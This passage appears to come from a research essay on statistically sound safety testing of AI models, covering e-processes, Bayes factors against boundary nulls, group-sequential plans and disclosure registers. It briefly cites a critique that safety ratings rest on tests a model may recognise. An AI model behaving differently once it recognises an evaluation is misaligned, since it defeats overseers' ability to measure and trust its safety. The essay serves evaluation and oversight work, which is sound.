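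A held-out test protects against training towards the test only if it differs in kind from the tests used in development. It also loses its value with use. As nostalgebraist acknowledged, a developer whose model fails the final test will presumably try to fix the problem, and the test then guides training like any other. The repaired version therefore needs another unused test.

Later Anthropic documents describe extensive testing during development, which is different from holding tests back. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says the company evaluated several snapshots from different stages of training, as well as the final candidate, to follow how dangerous capabilities developed. An April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as apparently Anthropic's best-aligned release so far and discloses that the company had found errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation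 processes. A test stays held out only if those processes keep its contents and results away from training.

The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a related criticism of a later model, arguing that its "very low" risk rating for alignment relies on measures of doubtful validity, tests that the model may recognise, and AI judges that closely resemble the model. The essay claims only that the card is more reassuring than its evidence justifies, not that the model is unsafe. Running more prompts from the same evaluations would not answer this criticism.

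*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and to halt development if they cannot. One such assumption is that a test had no influence on the model that passed it. To justify it, a developer would have to say who saw the results, when, and what they changed afterwards.

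## Which methods limit false passes under any stopping rule?

An e-process limits the chance of a false pass whatever the developer's reason for stopping, provided that the model stays the same and the developer reports every test. Other methods need fewer tests, but they limit that chance only if the developer keeps to a plan, or only for someone who accepts a prior. (Calculations without a named source are original.)

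### A fair bet against the null

Zhou and colleagues' audits use an e-process, which is a bettor's running capital over a series of fair bets. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) describes each bet as a ticket that costs one dollar and pays an amount that depends on the data. The bet is fair if its expected payout is at most one dollar when the null is true.

Suppose the highest failure rate allowed is 20%, a limit loose enough to show how this works with ten tests. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses simple bets to certify that a language model's error rate is below a limit. Here, a clean test multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.2λ and a failure multiplies it by 1 − 0.8λ, where λ, the size of the bet, can be anything from 0 to 1.25. Whatever λ is, the bet does not increase the capital on average if the model fails at least 20% of the time.

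The table shows two bettors' results over the same ten tests. The first uses λ = 0.9375, which gives multipliers of 1.1875 and 0.25, the Bayes factors for a failure rate of 5% against one of 20%. The second uses the largest bet allowed, which amounts to betting that the model never fails.

| Test | Result | Capital, betting on a rate of 5% | Capital, betting on no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 1.19 | 1.25 |
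| 2 | Clean | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| 3 | Clean | 1.67 | 1.95 |
| 4 | Failure | 0.42 | 0 |
| 5 | Clean | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | Clean | 0.59 | 0 |
| 7 | Clean | 0.70 | 0 |
| 8 | Clean | 0.83 | 0 |
| 9 | Clean | 0.99 | 0 |
| 10 | Clean | 1.17 | 0 |

The first bettor ends with 1.17, so the ten results are almost no evidence that the model is within the limit. With no more failures, this bettor's capital would reach 20 at test 27. The second bettor loses everything at test 4 and cannot recover, a mistake that *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* calls "betting the farm". A uniform prior split at 20% would give a Bayes factor of 8.4 for the same ten results because, under that prior, most unsafe models are again very bad.

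If a model fails at least 20% of the time, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. The developer can therefore stop and pass the model as soon as the capital reaches 20. But a developer who has continued through test 10 cannot report the capital of 1.67 from test 3 as the strength of the evidence, because the highest capital so far is not an e-process. An e-process has an expected value of at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested, but for a model that fails exactly 20% of the time, the expected highest capital, counting the starting capital, is already 1.15 after one test.

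Any Bayes factor against a single-point null is a fair bet, meaning that its expected value under the null is 1. That expected value is the sum, over all possible results, of each result's Bayes factor times its probability under the null. Since the Bayes factor is the result's probability under the safety claim divided by its probability under the null, each product equals the probability under the safety claim, and those probabilities add up to 1.

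### A safe prior for a null with many values

This cancellation usually fails when the null contains many values. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that the Bayes factor's expected value is then 1 only on average over the null's prior. Grünwald and colleagues found a way to choose that prior so that the bet is fair at every value in the null.

The developer first chooses a prior for the safety claim. This prior gives a probability to every possible set of results, as does each candidate prior for the null. The construction uses the null prior whose probabilities are closest to those of the safety claim, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average logarithm of the Bayes factor when the claim is true, so evidence for the claim builds up most slowly against the chosen null prior.

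The resulting bet is fair because its expected value is at most 1 at every value in the null. If it were above 1 at some value, moving a little of the null's prior there would bring the null closer to the claim, which is impossible if the prior was already the closest. *E-values for k-Sample Tests With Exponential Families* (2023) adds that, when the claim is true, no other fair bet grows faster on average. Grünwald and colleagues concede that letting one prior determine the other may feel "un-Bayesian".

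For the claim that a failure rate is below 1%, this method puts the null's whole prior at exactly 1%, which is the boundary null. Now suppose a developer suspects that an update has raised the failure rate from 1% to 3%, and the null is that both versions share one unknown rate. If each version gets one prompt, the closest null is a shared rate of 2%. The Bayes factor for a difference is 1.52 if only the new version fails, 0.49 if only the old one fails, 0.75 if both fail and just under 1 if neither does. When the shared rate is θ, the expected Bayes factor is 1 − 0.26(θ − 0.02)², which is never above 1. This test therefore limits false alarms for every shared rate, unlike the default Bayes factor for two-by-two tables. To limit the chance of missing a regression, the developer would need to make the regression the null.

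### Stopping early and adding studies

The safe prior for a composite null can depend on the number of prompts. If a developer plans 100 prompts per version and a manager ends the test after 60, the prior calculated for 100 may not be safe for 60. Recalculating the safe prior after every prompt does not solve the problem, because the resulting series of Bayes factors is generally not an e-process.

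Betting on one result at a time does not work either in this comparison. A 3% failure rate in the new version is compatible with the null, since the old version might also fail 3% of the time. The closest null then makes the same prediction as the claim, so the capital stays at 1. Betting on pairs, with one prompt for each version, avoids this, and the developer can stop after any pair.

Adding another complete study is simpler, because the capital from the first becomes the stake for the second. If a developer's study multiplies its starting capital by 8 and an outside laboratory's study of the same model multiplies its own by 3, the combined result is 24. The laboratory may choose its sample size and prior after seeing the developer's results, as long as it does so before collecting its own. Grünwald and colleagues call this optional continuation. The product has to include every study,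 even those that lower it. Results from several analyses of the same prompts cannot be multiplied, but they can be averaged with weights fixed in advance.

For a single failure rate, the boundary null allows both practices. The developer can stop after any test or add further studies.

### Plans with a fixed number of looks

In a group-sequential plan, the developer decides beforehand when to check the results and what will count as a pass each time. For example, the developer could check at the four points from the earlier example where the Bayes factor against the boundary null can reach 10, from 360 tests with no failures to 952 tests with three, and then stop permanently. Because testing ends there, the risk of a false pass stays below 5%, so the plan can also be described as a Bayesian design with a calibrated threshold.

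The table compares this plan with a fixed sample and with an e-process that has to reach 20. The e-process uses the same flat prior from 0 to 1%, and its figures are for a developer who gives up after 952 tests.

| Method | Earliest pass | Chance of a pass, true rate 1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.2% | Average tests, true rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 913 tests, at most four failures | 913 | 5.0% | 52% | 96% | 913 |
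| Four planned looks | 360 | 4.7% | 40% | 90% | 560 |
| E-process reaching 20 | 449 | 1.9% | 24% | 78% | 676 |

The four-look plan saves 39% of the tests for a model that fails 0.2% of the time, and reduces the model's chance of passing only slightly. The e-process saves fewer tests and reduces that chance more, because it reserves part of its 5% false-pass allowance for tests after number 952. Its developer can therefore continue past test 952 without breaking the guarantee. Under the four-look plan, continuing with the same threshold would raise the risk of a false pass towards 10%.

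If the risk of a false pass is too complicated to calculate, designers can simulate it and adjust the threshold until the risk is low enough. They need to simulate the value allowed by the null hypothesis that produces the most false passes. For a single failure rate, this is the limit itself. When comparing two versions, they also have to search over the old version's possible failure rates, because a design that is safe at one rate may not be safe at another. With 10,000 simulated runs, the estimate of a 5% risk has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

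*From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026) calibrates Bayesian designs and examines how they divide the permitted error among the looks at the data. With one of its strategies, every design used very little of the permitted error at the first look. At later looks, most designs fell between Pocock's plan, which makes early stopping easier, and the O'Brien–Fleming plan, which leaves most of the permitted error for the end.

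### Conservative priors from software reliability

A common proposal for safety-critical software that failed a test was to repair the fault, treat the program as new, and require it to pass the original test again. In 1997 Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed that this is not always cautious, and proposed Bayesian stopping rules instead.

Starting from a uniform prior, it takes 298 clean tests to reach a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1%. If there has been one failure and the repair made no difference, the total rises to 472 tests. A program that failed at test 10 would then need 462 more clean tests, so starting again and requiring only 298 is too lenient. A program that failed at test 200 would need 272 more, so starting again is stricter. A cautious tester could require whichever number is larger. The resulting posterior probability still holds only for people who accept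 the prior, and the rule puts no limit on false passes.

Later researchers in this field asked assessors for only part of a prior and assumed the worst about the rest. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1% and specifies nothing else. For a run of clean tests, the worst prior consistent with that belief puts half the probability at exactly 0.1% and half at exactly 1%. The assessor then needs 326 clean tests to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence in the 0.1% bound needs 569.

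This method also limits false passes when the prior is 50%. A probability of 95% then requires a Bayes factor of 19. The Bayes factor compares a failure rate of 0.1% with the boundary null, so a model with a rate of 1% or more has at most a one-in-19 chance of ever reaching 19. The disadvantage is that a single failure makes a pass impossible, because the worst prior then puts the favourable half of its probability at a rate of zero, which the failure rules out. To avoid this, the assessor would also have to state a lowest plausible rate.

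HIP-LLM, the method in which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues update a set of priors, is less extreme. It weights each kind of task by how often users are expected to request it, and can estimate the chance of a model completing a given number of future tasks without failing. It assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, which excludes agents that carry memory from one task to the next. It does not by itself limit false passes, and the number of tests needed depends on the most pessimistic prior in the set.

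### Sequential evaluation of language models

Several groups tested sequential methods on AI models in 2026, mostly for measuring ability. These methods can save a lot of work when a rough answer is enough. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to the recorded scores of 206 models that handle images and text. Stopping once a score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the work, similar to what Pilditch found with optstop. The method usually needed at most 40% of the benchmark to separate two models that differed by more than 2 points.

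Arviv and colleagues' sequential method could distinguish 76% of 1,000 pairs of models, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. However, the sequential method could use all 14,400 examples when needed, so the two did not have the same testing budget. Arviv and colleagues did not measure how often their method found a difference between equally good models. The method also assumes independent results, a number of looks fixed in advance and averages that are roughly normal. The last assumption is poor for rare failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, a batch of 100 tests has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and the results then show no variation from which to estimate the error.

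Models far from a boundary need the least testing. In *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), deciding which of 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, took 6.2% of the full evaluation. For the 20 highest-scoring models alone, it took 31%. Similarly, with a 1% safety limit, a model at 0.9% should need far more testing than one at 0.1%.

*CELEUS* (2026) uses an e-process and aims to get more information from each marked answer. It favours questions on which a smaller model's predictions are likely to be wrong, and uses those predictions to fill in for questions not yet marked. On three benchmarks it needed 54% to 62% fewer marked answers than a plain e-process to produce an interval 5 points wide. In simulations its intervals missed the true value 2.1% of the time, within the 5% allowed. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, missed it 16.1% of the time because it used the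 same results to group the questions and to calculate the interval. CELEUS reduces marking, which may require human experts, but it still runs the model on every question, so it would save little for a developer whose main expense is running an agent.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than more elaborate rules. If a rule makes some questions very unlikely to be picked, the bettor has to keep every bet small in case one of them comes up.

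Methods with the same guarantee can also require very different numbers of tests. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a general formula to certify that a model's error rate is below a limit, and the formula remains valid whenever testing stops. For a 1% limit and 95% confidence, it requires about 32,300 error-free tests, compared with 449 for the Bayes factor with a flat prior. The formula allows for as much random variation as a 50% failure rate would produce, although results vary much less when failures are rare.

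Separate guarantees for every category also require more tests than one guarantee for an overall average. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares the two. In a simplified case with equally weighted categories, the number of tests needed to reach a verdict grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. A developer who wants a separate interval for each of ten kinds of harm should therefore expect to run at least ten times as many tests.

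### Objections and replies

The main objection to e-processes is that they reject too many good models. In the simulation by Patra and Jha with 100 looks, an e-value method gave false positives in only 2.2% of runs, less than half of the 5% allowed. Grünwald and colleagues reply that stopping early can make up for the stricter threshold. In their preliminary experiments with t-tests, a well-chosen e-process needed about as much data on average as the standard test. The comparison above is less encouraging for rare failures. If a developer knows the largest number of tests it can run, a group-sequential plan is the better choice. An e-process is worth using when nobody can say in advance how long testing will last or who will continue it.

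A second objection is that a limit on false passes doesn't show how probable the safety claim is. This is true of e-processes in general, but the Bayes factor against the boundary null can be used to put a lower bound on that probability. Whenever it is above 1, any other prior on the null would give an equal or higher Bayes factor. Someone who starts at even odds and accepts the developer's prior for safe models should therefore end with odds of at least 20 to 1 in favor of the claim when this Bayes factor reaches 20.

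Tests that depend on each other, such as repeated attempts at the same task, are harder to handle because they can invalidate the guarantee. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models understand price charts, addresses this by betting on whole blocks of related items. It does not rely on shuffling, because items from the same block stay related in any order.

Betting on blocks restores the guarantee but greatly reduces how much evidence the results can provide. If a developer tries 36 independent tasks ten times each and sees no failures, the 360 results count as only 36 bets. Each bet can multiply the capital by at most 1/0.99, so the final value cannot exceed 1.44. Kaur's rough correction gave a Bayes factor of about 3 for the same results, but only by assuming a correlation of 0.1. Trying new tasks is therefore much more useful than repeating old ones.

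### What a report has to disclose

To check a pass, a reader needs the results of every run in order, including abandoned runs and runs on versions that failed. The report should label each result with the exact version of the model, its instructions and its filters. It should also show which prompts belong to the same task, since the reader cannot otherwise judge whether the tests were independent.

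The developer should state the stopping rule and why testing ended. Readers cannot calculate the false-pass rate of a group-sequential plan without knowing the planned looks. An e-process does not need a planned stopping rule, but the reason for stopping may still provide information that the results do not.

The prior needs two parts, one for safe models and one for unsafe ones. The share of the null's prior that lies just above the limit is useful to report, because a small share means the test is weak against models slightly over the limit. When a developer splits the uniform prior at 1%, for example, only about 1% of the null's probability lies between 1% and 2%. The next table shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of prior by giving results under other priors for 360 clean tests.

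| Assumed failure rates of safe models | Assumed failure rates of unsafe models | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5% | All 1% | 6.1 |
| Evenly spread, 0 to 1% | All 1% | 10 |
| All zero | All 1% | 37 |
| Evenly spread, 0 to 1% | Evenly spread, 1% to 10% | 330 |
| Evenly spread, 0 to 1% | Evenly spread, 1% to 100% | 3,600 |

Current advice to AI evaluators covers only part of this. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI asks for details of the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. These details would help someone repeat an evaluation, but they don't include stopping rules, abandoned runs or priors. Medicine has more specific guidance. Patra and Jha list trial reporting standards updated in 2025 and a draft guideline on trials whose design can change as results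 come in. The draft is from the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and companies.

Disclosure after testing still depends on the developer's honesty about failed runs. A register would reduce this dependence by requiring the developer to record, before each run, the model version, the source of the prompts, the prior, the pass mark and any maximum number of tests. If the register shows ten runs and the developer publishes one, readers know that nine are missing.

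Psychology offers some evidence that committing to a plan in advance matters. Journals accept Registered Reports based on the study's plan, before anyone knows the results. Patra and Jha cite a comparison in which 44% of these reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of standard articles. Selective publication may not explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

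A register leaves out informal tests that nobody enters. An auditor could look for them by comparing the register with usage logs from the computers that run the model, but only if the company shared those logs.
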